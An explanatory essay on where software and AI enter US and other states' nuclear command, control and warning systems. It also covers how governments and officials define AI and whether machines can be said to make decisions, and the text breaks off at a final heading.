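# Does AI Make Decisions or Only Process Information? The Dispute over Defining Artificial Intelligence in Military and Nuclear Command

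## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where software enters it

Some officials describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a set of mathematical and logical methods for processing information. Under that description, people make every decision. Others, as well as several laws, define AI by what it produces, including decisions.

In most uses of AI, people can tolerate some vagueness about whether the software makes decisions, because they can notice a bad result and correct it. Mistakes with nuclear weapons are much harder to correct. In the United States, the president alone can order their use, may have only minutes to think, and cannot call the missiles back. The president also learns of an incoming attack only through sensors, computers and the officers who read them. So it matters much more here whether anything the software does along the way amounts to deciding.

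Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. The American system includes more than 200 separate acquisition programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with officials and outside experts.

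### The American timetable

The president would have the least time to decide in a large Russian missile attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), long-range missiles from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the U.S. coast in perhaps half that. If the president wants to fire America's land-based missiles before the attack can destroy them, every step has to happen within that time.

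*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), by a former missile launch officer, describes those steps minute by minute, starting with the launch of a Russian missile. Two military commands do most of the early work: NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
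|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their first level of confidence |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and the teams confirm the attack |
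| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

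These are one expert's estimates, not official figures, and others divide the half hour differently. Blair's schedule gives the president about seven minutes to deliberate after the first briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing options, after subtracting the time officers need to establish that the attack is real. The estimates may differ partly because they define deliberation differently. Blair's schedule doesn't work for a missile fired from a submarine close to shore, because the warhead could land at about minute 15, before the president has finished deliberating.

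A president could respond after this deadline, as the Congressional Research Service points out, because submarines at sea might survive an attack and bombers can take off early. A president could also order a first strike, when no incoming missiles would limit the time to decide.

### Detecting and tracking the missiles

A missile's engines burn for four to seven minutes, and satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat. Radars detect the missile later. In the early Minuteman era, the United States also relied on coastal radars to detect launches from submarines, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast to go undetected for their whole flight.

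The sensors send back a stream of brightness readings and radar echoes. Computers turn these into tracks, which are estimates of where an object started, how fast it is moving and where it will come down. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the software that identifies a launch and its trajectory as rule-based AI, whose results go to human operators for validation.

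Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule might mark a heat source as a possible missile and alert the operator if the source is brighter than a given level and climbs along a path that a rocket could follow. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace any alert back to the rule that produced it. Mishra and Reiner write that military planners have favoured such software in nuclear systems for this reason. Its weakness is that the rules cover only what their writers thought of. Not everyone would call such a program AI, and official definitions differ on whether it is.

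A single sensor is rarely conclusive, so software next merges data from many sources into one picture, a step called fusion. The United States already uses rule-based AI to combine data from several command centres for early warning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NORAD also has a newer tool, Pathfinder, which draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner explain that before Pathfinder, those data were in separate systems and nobody at NORAD could see them all together.

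US Space Command and STRATCOM divide responsibility for these systems. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's written questions to a nominee for STRATCOM commander, notes that US Space Command now runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. STRATCOM is still responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole.

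### Sorting missiles from everything else

Tracks have to be classified, since a satellite launch, a test or a faulty sensor can also produce one. Developers have been trying machine learning for this task.

A machine-learning program gets its rule from examples instead of from a programmer's list of conditions. Engineers label past tracks as missiles or something else, then run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a mathematical formula until its outputs mostly match the labels. Given a new track, the trained program returns a label or a score for how closely the track resembles the missiles in its training data. Deep learning works the same way but uses a much larger formula built in many layers. It works better on complicated patterns such as images, but even its builders often cannot explain a particular result. No country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack,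 so the training data have to come from tests, other launches and simulation.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) surveys efforts to use AI in missile warning. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other proposals would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with signatures from earlier ones, or look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi describes these as things AI could do for operators, and they are not evidence that a trained model already sorts real nuclear warnings.

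The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has asked companies for AI that merges radar, video, satellite images and classified reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats. Its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. New data must reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The unit also asked for pictures that operators can read, a direct machine-to-machine feed for automated command and control, confidence scores, and a record of where each piece of data came from. It is unclear how far the project belongs to NC3. Agahi treats it as part of the modernisation of nuclear early warning, whereas Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported it as an aid to missile defence.

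### Officers assess the warning

About four minutes in, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile attack. If their confidence is medium or high, the matter goes to the president. People make this assessment. Agahi describes current systems as detecting and tracking semi-automatically, with operators still interpreting the data. False alarms have reached this stage before.

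Software could give the officers information beyond tracks. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that estimate the probability of different scenarios from force movements and other indicators, and programs that search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. They also describe image-recognition software that helps analysts watch mobile launchers and submarines. Most of this software would have its effect in the days before a launch, by shaping what the officers expect to see. Agahi cautions that, in the minutes after a launch, judging whether it is a genuine threat is a separate task from detecting it and requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

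### Leaders confer and the president hears the options

The president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers, if staff can reach them in time. According to Blair, most of them only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander explains the options and their consequences, chiefly civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends an option. Meanwhile, computers update the predicted impact areas as radar data arrive.

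Planners wrote those options long before the crisis, in a book kept inside the "football", the case that a military aide carries near the president. The president can ask STRATCOM for a different option only if time allows. AI could therefore be used years ahead, to help draft war plans, or during the crisis, to help compare options. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop rated planning, targeting and decision support among the higher-risk uses of AI. They rated early warning as lower-stakes, at least where rule-based software merges data streams, but grew more worried when discussion turned to generative AI, which produces new text or images.

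The best-known generative systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These are machine-learning programs trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, until it responds usefully to questions and instructions. It builds a reply one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. It can summarise a stack of reports or draft a list of options in seconds, and developers can connect it to databases and other software so that it can also carry out tasks. It can also state false things fluently. Letting it retrieve passages from trusted documents reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

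The public does not know whether anyone has proposed using a language model in American nuclear command itself. The workshop's participants could not tell whether the United States was considering generative AI there, though they thought it might suit related work in training, war games and intelligence. They also observed that much of the existing system is too old to run modern AI. Mishra and Reiner expect that within a few years, software for military command in general will generate and compare several courses of action in seconds.

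Official language has moved in the same direction. The Defense Department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI and referred only to new technology for "information display and data analysis". By 2025 STRATCOM was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human "in the loop".

### The order goes out

The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. The president reads identifying codes aloud from a card called the "biscuit" and names an attack plan. Officers in the Pentagon war room then write a message about half the length of a tweet, containing the launch time, the chosen plan, and the codes that unlock the missiles and prove the order is genuine. Computers and radio links carry the message to the launch crews.

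This technology is old and has a narrow function, but people can still make mistakes with it. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly relayed a practice launch order as a real one. Proposals for using AI at this stage concern the communication links. The Federation of American Scientists lists verifying identities and signals, and perhaps maintaining operations where communications have failed. It recommended barring AI from launch authority.

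*Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, describes how crews of the older Minuteman II system heard an alarm and then a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message and unlocked a small red safe. The launch sequence took less than five minutes. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, cites a 1975 RAND estimate of "about seven minutes" from the president's decision to missiles at high altitude. Today's timing is similar, since on Blair's schedule the first land-based missiles launch about five minutes after the president gives the order, in a firing sequence that engineers programmed in advance.

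AI also has a more routine role in maintaining those missiles. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported that the Air Force was seeking a single AI interface for about 60 separate systems used in Minuteman III maintenance. Participants in the Federation's workshop saw little risk in using AI for maintenance.

### Other nuclear states

Russia comes closest to the American pattern, with warning satellites, large radars and land-based missiles ready to fire quickly. The Russian president has the authority to order a launch, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have command terminals, and outsiders do not know for certain whether the president could act without them. In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made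 a launch within minutes impractical, but it has been building the satellites, radars and silos that would make one possible.

Britain and France have much less need to decide within the half hour before a missile lands. Each keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea that should survive a first strike, so neither has to fire based on a warning alone. The British prime minister and the French president hold the authority to launch. Each new prime minister also writes sealed instructions for the submarine commanders, in case an attack destroys the government.

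All four governments publish little about the software in these systems. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that, given so little information, a government could assume the worst and believe that its adversary had connected early-warning sensors directly to an automated launch.

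## How governments and officials define artificial intelligence

Governments have defined AI in three main ways. Some definitions describe the techniques AI consists of, such as statistical or logical methods. Others compare AI with people, describing it as technology that reproduces human thinking or does work that would otherwise require it. A third group lists what the system produces, which may be predictions, recommendations or decisions. Whether a definition includes the word "decision" depends largely on which approach its drafters chose, and leaving the word out need not imply that AI never decides anything.

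Russia defines AI in a 2019 presidential decree, which Vladimir Putin amended in 2024, and in the Defence Ministry's *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary*. An encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles, also has an entry on AI, which the Russian arms-control researcher Dmitry Stefanovich quotes in English. The United States has two statutory definitions, in section 238(g) of the defence act for 2019 and in title 15 of the US Code. It also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which dozens of states have endorsed. The European Commission proposed a definition in 2021, and the EU adopted a different one in its AI Act of 2024. Many of these drafters borrowed from the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published in 2019 and revised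 in 2023. The think tank Brookings (2024) published an unofficial glossary by American experts for talks with Chinese counterparts.

| Text | Kind | Operative words | Does it mention decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposal, Annex I (2021) | Method | "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods" | Not in the annex, but the article that relies on it does |
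| Strategic Missile Forces encyclopaedia | Imitation | "imitate human intellectual activity (perception and logical conclusion)" | Only "decision support systems", as an application |
| Russian decree (2019, amended 2024) | Imitation | "search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm" (translated) | Unclear, because the Russian word for "solution" also means "decision" |
| Russian *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* | Imitation, with a list of outputs | Cybernetic devices that replace human intellectual activity (paraphrased) | Yes, and automatic commands too |
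| Political Declaration (2023) | Imitation | "tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence" | No |
| Brookings glossary | Imitation | "making predictions, or taking action" | No, but it mentions action |
| OECD (2019) | Output | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes |
| OECD (2023) | Output | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Output | "formulate options for information or action" | Yes |
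| EU AI Act (2024) | Output | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes |
| US defence act for 2019, section 238(g) | Mixed | "a set of techniques, including machine learning" | Yes, in one of five clauses |

### Mathematical and logical methods

In one description, AI consists of mathematical and logical methods for processing information, and people make every decision. None of the official texts in the table contains both claims.

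The claim about what AI is made of is correct but limited. Any AI program, including a large language model, runs as arithmetic and logical operations on stored numbers. Some specialists dislike the term AI because it suggests something more. In the slides *Искусственный интеллект или машинное обучение* ("Artificial Intelligence or Machine Learning"), Nemchenko (2023) called AI the media counterpart of Star Wars, Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, which he regards as a bluff. He wrote the slides for a research centre linked to the Russian foreign ministry's university and the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey, so they show an opinion in Russian defence circles, not the government's position.

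According to Stefanovich, the Missile Forces encyclopaedia also divides research on military AI into knowledge-based systems, "neurosystems" and heuristic search. A knowledge-based system stores facts and rules from human experts and applies them to new cases. "Neurosystems" presumably means neural networks, the layered formulas behind deep learning. Heuristic search uses rules of thumb to look for a solution when there are too many possibilities to check one by one.

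The European Commission used much the same groups in April 2021. Annex I of its proposed AI Act listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The third group included Bayesian estimation, which revises an estimate as new evidence comes in. Software had to use at least one of these techniques to qualify as AI.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, software that used a listed technique counted as artificial intelligence only if it also generated outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The definition therefore combined the Commission's list of techniques with a reference to decisions, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict between the two.

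The EU dropped the list mainly because it covered too much. Companies have used ordinary statistics to forecast sales for decades, and the annex would have classed much of that software as AI. In December 2022 the EU's member states cut the statistical group from their version, to separate AI from simpler programs. A fixed list also goes out of date, and the Commission had reserved the power to update this one. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 instead used wording close to the OECD's, as did the final Act. The Act's preamble gives three reasons for the new wording: legal certainty, agreement with international organisations and flexibility as the technology changes.

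Even a perfect list of techniques could not show that people make every decision. One program might fire a missile whenever a sensor reading passes a threshold, while another only shows the reading to an officer. Both consist entirely of mathematical and logical operations on information, but they differ in what engineers have connected them to.

Someone who holds the view could reply that the first program only carries out a decision its programmers made earlier. That may be right, but it is an argument about what counts as a decision, and it would apply equally to software that used none of the listed techniques.

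### Imitation of human thinking

The Missile Forces encyclopaedia defines military AI as a field of research into models, systems and devices that imitate human intellectual activity (perception and logical conclusion). "Logical conclusion" probably translates the standard Russian term for inference, the derivation of one statement from others. On a narrow reading, AI perceives and infers, and someone else decides what to do about the result.

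The rest of the entry makes that reading hard to defend. It lists three applications for the Missile Forces: decision support, expert systems, and "intelligent systems and weapons", chiefly missile guidance. An expert system answers questions in a specialist field and can explain its answers, so it fits that reading well. But a guidance system steers the missile without an officer approving each correction. Stefanovich considers the definition somewhat limited because it mostly describes "narrow" AI, meaning software for particular tasks.

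Putin's October 2019 decree approving a national AI strategy defines AI more broadly, as a set of technologies that can imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. The original text gave self-learning and the search for solutions without a predetermined algorithm as examples of these functions. The February 2024 amendment removed self-learning and added that the results may exceed human ones.

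The decree's word for "solutions" is a form of *resheniye*, which in Russian can mean either the answer to a problem or a decision. "Solutions" is the natural translation here because the phrase comes from the language of problem-solving, but the word alone doesn't show whether the decree attributes decisions to AI.

The Russian *Military Encyclopedic Dictionary* describes AI much more directly, as a network of cybernetic devices that replaces human intellectual activity and provides the basis for automated control systems. The uses it lists include searching for, recognising and analysing information, developing recommendations and decisions, and automatically creating and issuing commands. The dictionary thus attributes to AI what Russian officials usually promise it won't do. The two are compatible, since a dictionary can describe what a technology is capable of while the ministry restricts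 how its forces use it.

The Political Declaration and the Brookings glossary both define AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that need human intelligence. The glossary takes its wording from the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, and its examples range from recognising patterns to "taking action", either digitally or through autonomous physical systems. Neither text mentions decisions, but people use intelligence to make them, so a machine that fits the definition might make decisions too.

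Definitions of this kind also have an unstable boundary. Before electronic computers existed, "computer" was a job title for people who calculated by hand, which required intelligence. A pocket calculator would therefore count as AI if the definition covered any task that a person would have to think to do. If the definition covers only tasks that *normally* require human intelligence, it stops covering a task once machines do it routinely. Missile tracking might then have been AI in 1960 and ordinary software by 1990, even if its contribution to a warning had not changed.

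### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Congress copied this almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now 15 U.S.C. 9401. Congress added that the system perceives its environment, automatically turns what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to formulate options. Executive orders by both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have relied on this definition.

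Because the list uses "or", a system that only makes predictions qualifies as AI. A legislature that adopts this wording therefore accepts that some AI systems make decisions and leaves open whether any particular one does.

The OECD's 2023 revision allows a system's objectives to be implicit and no longer requires humans to have defined them. It adds "content" to the list of outputs, to cover systems that write text or make images. The system must also infer from its input how to generate output, which excludes some software that the older wording would have covered. The revised definition describes a system that generates outputs "such as" decisions, rather than one that can "make" decisions, as in 2019. The newer phrase is slightly more cautious about who or what decides, but it keeps the word "decisions".

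The OECD explained what it meant by "decision" in a 2024 memorandum. It ranked AI outputs by how much they involve people, from predictions, which involve them most, to decisions, which involve them least. In its example, a car's driver-assistance system might predict that a patch of the camera image is a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to apply the brakes. The European Commission's February 2025 guidance on the AI Act similarly treats a decision as an output that takes effect without human intervention.

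A car can make decisions in this sense without understanding what a pedestrian is or why hitting one would be bad. Someone who believes that only people can decide, because only people can weigh reasons, could accept everything the OECD says about cars and object only to its use of the word "decision".

The EU AI Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording. China's 2022 national standard for AI terminology also lists decisions among the outputs of an AI system, along with content, predictions and recommendations, so attributing decisions to AI is not unique to Western law.

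The EU's AI Act does not cover nuclear command, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France, the EU's only nuclear-armed member, could therefore use any AI in its nuclear forces without breaching the Act. The Act's definition of AI is still good evidence of how European legislators describe the technology.

### Texts that combine the approaches

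In section 238(g), which is older than 15 U.S.C. 9401, Congress listed five things that the term AI includes rather than choosing one approach. A system needs to fit only one of them. One clause defines AI by method, as a set of techniques for approximating a cognitive task. Two others define it by imitation, covering systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning or similar abilities, and systems designed to think or act like a human. Another covers systems that learn from data, or that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". The last covers systems that act rationally and achieve their goals through means including "decision making, and acting".

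Under this law, Pentagon officials could truthfully describe AI either as a set of techniques or as something that makes decisions and acts on them. Congress left section 238(g) in force when it adopted the OECD's wording less than three years later. The White House budget office used section 238(g) in its 2024 rules for federal agencies, but added that a system doesn't count as AI if human-defined rules alone determine its behaviour. The 2024 rules did not apply to national security systems.

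The Brookings glossary was written to help prevent this sort of confusion between countries. Since 2019, Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts for unofficial talks on AI and national security. The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so each side could see what the other meant by a term. The American glossary is unofficial but draws on government documents where possible.

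The glossary also uses "decision" inconsistently. It defines a "decision point" as a moment when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision, which makes deciding a human activity, but it defines "AI controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's "decisionmaking process and output". It has no entry for "decision" itself, so experts who were taking particular care over words apparently saw no need to explain one they used for both people and software.

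### What officials promise AI will not do

Officials usually describe AI in command systems as help for the people who decide. For example, the contractor RTI was upgrading Russia's National Defence Control Center, which provides centralised combat control of the armed forces under the General Staff, with software that includes AI. In TASS's *AI to assist Russian military brass in decision-making, says hi-tech manufacturer*, RTI's chief executive, Pavel Laptayev, said that "the military does not plan to delegate decision making to artificial intelligence" and that his company was working on "decision-making assistance". Officers would get the information they needed for a sound decision, including what forces they had and the situation in subordinate units.

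General Anthony Cotton took a similar position as head of STRATCOM. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he wanted to use AI to process the huge amount of data about the country's nuclear weapons more efficiently, but that a human would always decide what to do with the weapons.

Research on Russian military thinking finds the same division of labour. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, described the Russian ministry's idea of AI as "a data analysis enabler and a decision-making aide". CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals, finds that doctrine mainly expects AI to process and interpret sensor data and to help commanders by forecasting, generating scenarios and recommending what to do. Commanders keep formal authority. The Russian military rates its image and audio processing as fairly mature, while its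 software for analysing text, which higher-level decision support depends on, is still experimental.

A more recent Russian promise concerns civil nuclear power and is no evidence about warheads or launch orders. It is easy to misread because Alexei Likhachev, who made it, heads Rosatom, the state corporation that runs Russia's nuclear power stations and also makes its warheads. On 30 November 2026 he told journalists that AI would not receive management functions or directly control nuclear power, according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ не будет управлять атомной энергетикой России, заявил Лихачев* (2026). He said people had to check AI and prevent its mistakes. Rosatom hopes to use AI in the 2030s to improve the design, construction and operation of its civil nuclear facilities.

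A headline can also word such a statement differently from the official who made it. In *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства* ("AI has already become a factor in military superiority"), Sotak (2026) interviewed Dmitry Shcherbinin, a Russian deputy defence minister, for the newspaper Kommersant. They discussed Svod, a set of digital services that Russian forces now use to share battlefield information, including target locations. Shcherbinin said that Svod provides situational awareness and does not automate the command of troops.

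RIA Novosti, the state news agency, covered the same interview in *В Минобороны рассказали о боевой апробации ИИ для принятия решений* (2026), whose headline refers to combat trials of AI "for making decisions". The opening sentence describes AI that allows decision-making on the battlefield, but it is unclear from the Russian whether the AI or a soldier makes the decision. In the agency's direct quotations, Shcherbinin says that NATO countries use such *resheniya*, the plural of the ambiguous word in Putin's decree, and that some of Russia's are in combat trials. He almost certainly means "solutions", as in software solutions, so the article is weak evidence that a deputy minister said AI makes decisions.

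Putin seems to have come closer to saying that AI makes decisions. Telyashev (2026) reported in *Путин вспомнил историю о советском ракетчике на фоне внедрения ИИ в ВПК* that Putin said the decisions AI takes will matter more as its use in defence grows. The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and Putin went on to praise human intuition.

All these assurances concern how people intend to use AI, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI by its nature cannot make decisions. Laptayev said that the military does not plan to delegate decisions, but if software were incapable of making them, the question of delegating them would not arise. He may have been speaking loosely and meant only that no program will trigger an action that an officer now orders. Even so, he was describing a choice about how to build a command system, which the General Staff could later change.

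### A spreadsheet, a missile-tracking filter and a language model

The definitions disagree most about simple software. A spreadsheet might add up a column of figures, fit a trend line and turn a cell red if next month's forecast is too high. It is AI under a bare definition by method, because it processes information by mathematical and logical methods. It probably also qualifies under the Commission's 2021 proposal, since it uses a statistical approach and produces a prediction. Definitions based on imitating human intelligence give no clear answer, because clerks once did this work in their heads but few people now think it requires intelligence. The OECD's 2019 wording seems to include the spreadsheet. The EU AI Act excludes it, and the Commission's guidance gives standard spreadsheet software as an example of what the Act does not cover.

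A missile-tracking filter matters more for nuclear warning. Radar measurements are noisy, so tracking software combines each new measurement with a prediction from the earlier ones. A common method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 100 kilometres, with a typical error of 2 kilometres, and the radar then measures 103 kilometres, with a typical error of 1 kilometre. The filter squares the errors to get 4 and 1, then calculates what fraction of the way to move towards the measurement: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Its new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 102.4 kilometres. It then predicts the next position and repeats the calculation with each new measurement.

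A filter that tracks a missile applies mathematics to information. It is also a form of Bayesian estimation, which Annex I listed by name, so a definition by method includes it. It fits 15 U.S.C. 9401 well because it takes in measurements, maintains a model of the missile's motion and predicts where the missile will be. Whether it qualifies under the Russian decree seems doubtful, since it is clearly a predetermined algorithm. The EU definition is also hard to apply. The filter infers a position from its input, but people specified every step of the calculation, and the preamble of the AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules people have defined.

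A government's promise to keep AI out of missile warning could mean different things depending on how it defines AI. If AI means mathematical and logical methods, the government would have to switch off the tracking software that warning centres rely on. Under the EU's definition, it could keep the promise and still let hand-written rules raise an alarm, or even launch a missile, with no person involved. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI, so they would consider the promise broken in that case.

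A large language model qualifies under every definition in the table because it consists of mathematical operations, does things that until recently only people could do, and produces content and recommendations. Whether it also produces decisions, in the OECD's sense, depends on what it is connected to. Suppose a model compares three courses of action and writes that the second is best. That sentence is a recommendation if it appears on a commander's screen, but a decision if engineers have connected the model to a program that carries out whichever option it names.

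## Three meanings of "decision" and which of them a machine can satisfy

In arguments about AI and military command, "decision" can mean selection, judgement or authorisation. Machines already make selections. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could exercise judgement, and authorisation depends on whom the law or the chain of command entitles to act. Officials who promise that only people will decide about nuclear weapons would probably accept the OECD's example of a braking car, because they mean something else by "decision".

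### Selection, judgement and authorisation

Selection means picking one option from several by some rule. A satnav that compares three routes and displays the quickest has made a selection. So has missile-defence software that works out which interceptor to fire at which incoming warhead. The rule can be as simple as taking the largest number, and the machine doesn't have to understand the options.

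Judgement means weighing reasons and values and choosing a course of action because of them. A woman deciding whether her father should move into a nursing home weighs his safety against his wish to stay in his own house, with no common unit for measuring the two. A commander faces the same kind of problem when he must decide whether to bomb a bridge that both enemy troops and fleeing civilians are crossing. If he listed the arguments on both sides and then tossed a coin, he would have made a selection but not a judgement, because the arguments would not have affected the result.

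Authorisation means an act with official effect by someone entitled to perform it. A doctor's signature on a prescription allows a pharmacist to hand over the drug. A president's launch order similarly authorises missile crews to launch. The crews can check the order's codes, but not how carefully the president thought about it.

People, too, can have judgement without authority, or the reverse. An adviser who has studied the war plans for twenty years may have excellent judgement about them but no power to order anything. A president who accepts the first recommendation to attack without thinking has authorised the attack with almost no judgement.

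When the OECD and the European Commission say that AI makes decisions, they mean selections that take effect without a person. General Cotton's assurance about American nuclear weapons mainly concerns authorisation. Both descriptions could be true of the same command system. Software might select which tracks to display as missiles and which attack option to list first, while only the president could order a launch.

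War-game designers also speak freely of machines making decisions. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives, and the designers required it to produce "a single Russian decision" each turn. The participants would have understood that these decisions gave ChatGPT no authority over the Russian army.

Part of the dispute disappears once everyone explains which meaning they intend. The rest is mostly about judgement. Someone who argues that AI can't decide because it only does mathematics is usually claiming that mathematics can't amount to weighing reasons, and that claim could be wrong.

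### Weizenbaum, Smith and Dennett on whether machines can judge

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, distinguishes deciding from choosing in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). According to Just Tech's short guide to the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

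Weizenbaum was one of the best-known critics of AI, but he accepted that computers decide. He distinguished deciding, which is close to selection, from choosing, which is close to judgement. His argument did not depend on computers staying simple. *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), an essay on his work in Front Porch Republic, notes that he thought a computer might one day develop a sense of itself, and that he was willing to consider it a kind of animal. He still thought people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would lack compassion and wisdom.

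Programmers no longer have to write down what compassion requires, which is one problem for Weizenbaum's objection. A language model learns from a great deal of text in which people describe grief, mercy and shame, and it can include all of these in an answer about whether to bomb the bridge. Weizenbaum could reply that the model has never lost anyone, so its words about grief are only words. But he would then no longer be objecting that the machine leaves something out, and he would have to explain why its lack of experience matters even when its answers are as humane as a good person's.

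The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called what computers do "reckoning" in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2019 essay in Scientific American. He took the word from Thomas Hobbes and used it to mean manipulating representations that someone has given the system as input. In his view, this covers both older AI, which reasoned step by step from a few clear facts, and deep learning, which combines a very large number of weak clues. He thought a system with judgement would also have to be concerned with the world itself, be able to tell appearance from reality, have something at stake, and care whether it was right.

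Smith gave the example of a coffee cup that seems to leap two inches into the air. Because he knows that cups don't do that, he would doubt his own perception and suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk. An officer in a warning centre needs the same ability when the screen shows an attack that makes no sense in the circumstances, because even perfectly clear data may be wrong.

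Engineers can program some of this. Software can compare satellite and radar reports and flag a sensor that disagrees with the rest. Smith answered that no finite model of the world captures everything that might matter, so a good judge must also be ready to question the model.

Smith's standard is so demanding, though, that people often fail to meet it. He claimed only that humans have judgement "at their best". A tired officer who works through a checklist is reckoning, in Smith's terms, and a president with seven minutes to deliberate is unlikely to be at his or her best either. If falling short of the standard rules out a machine as a decision-maker, it sometimes rules out a person too. Smith's view is also hard to test, because he could count even superhuman problem-solving as reckoning and he offered no way to find out whether a particular system cares about anything.

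In "Intentional Systems" (1971) and *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. One can work from its physics, work from what its designers built it to do, or treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals and ask what it would rationally do. He called the last approach the intentional stance. His standard example was a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by following the current through its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the machine wants to win and can see the threats on the board. Dennett held that if this method works reliably and nothing simpler works as well, the machine has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* decides.

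Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, take a position similar to his. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that an AI in a war game "functionally makes decisions". They leave open whether it has a mind, and argue that anyone facing an AI-assisted adversary needs to predict the AI's output either way.

The philosopher Ned Block published the classic objection to views like Dennett's in 1981. He imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour and looked up the right one each time. Someone talking to it would predict its replies very well by treating it as intelligent, but the machine would not be thinking. So it seems to matter how a system produces its behaviour, as well as what the behaviour is. Defenders of Dennett usually answer that such a store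 of replies would be impossibly large, and that any real machine that behaved so well would have to do something much cleverer than look up answers.

But real machines can partly resemble Block's. In a set of Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been reproducing the historical record. Anyone who treated it as an emperor trying to win would have predicted that move badly, so by Dennett's test it was not much of a decision-maker at that point. An advantage of Dennett's view is that people can check it case by case, but it cannot show that a machine deserves trust or authority, because a machine's mistakes can be predictable too.

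### A tax letter and a credit score

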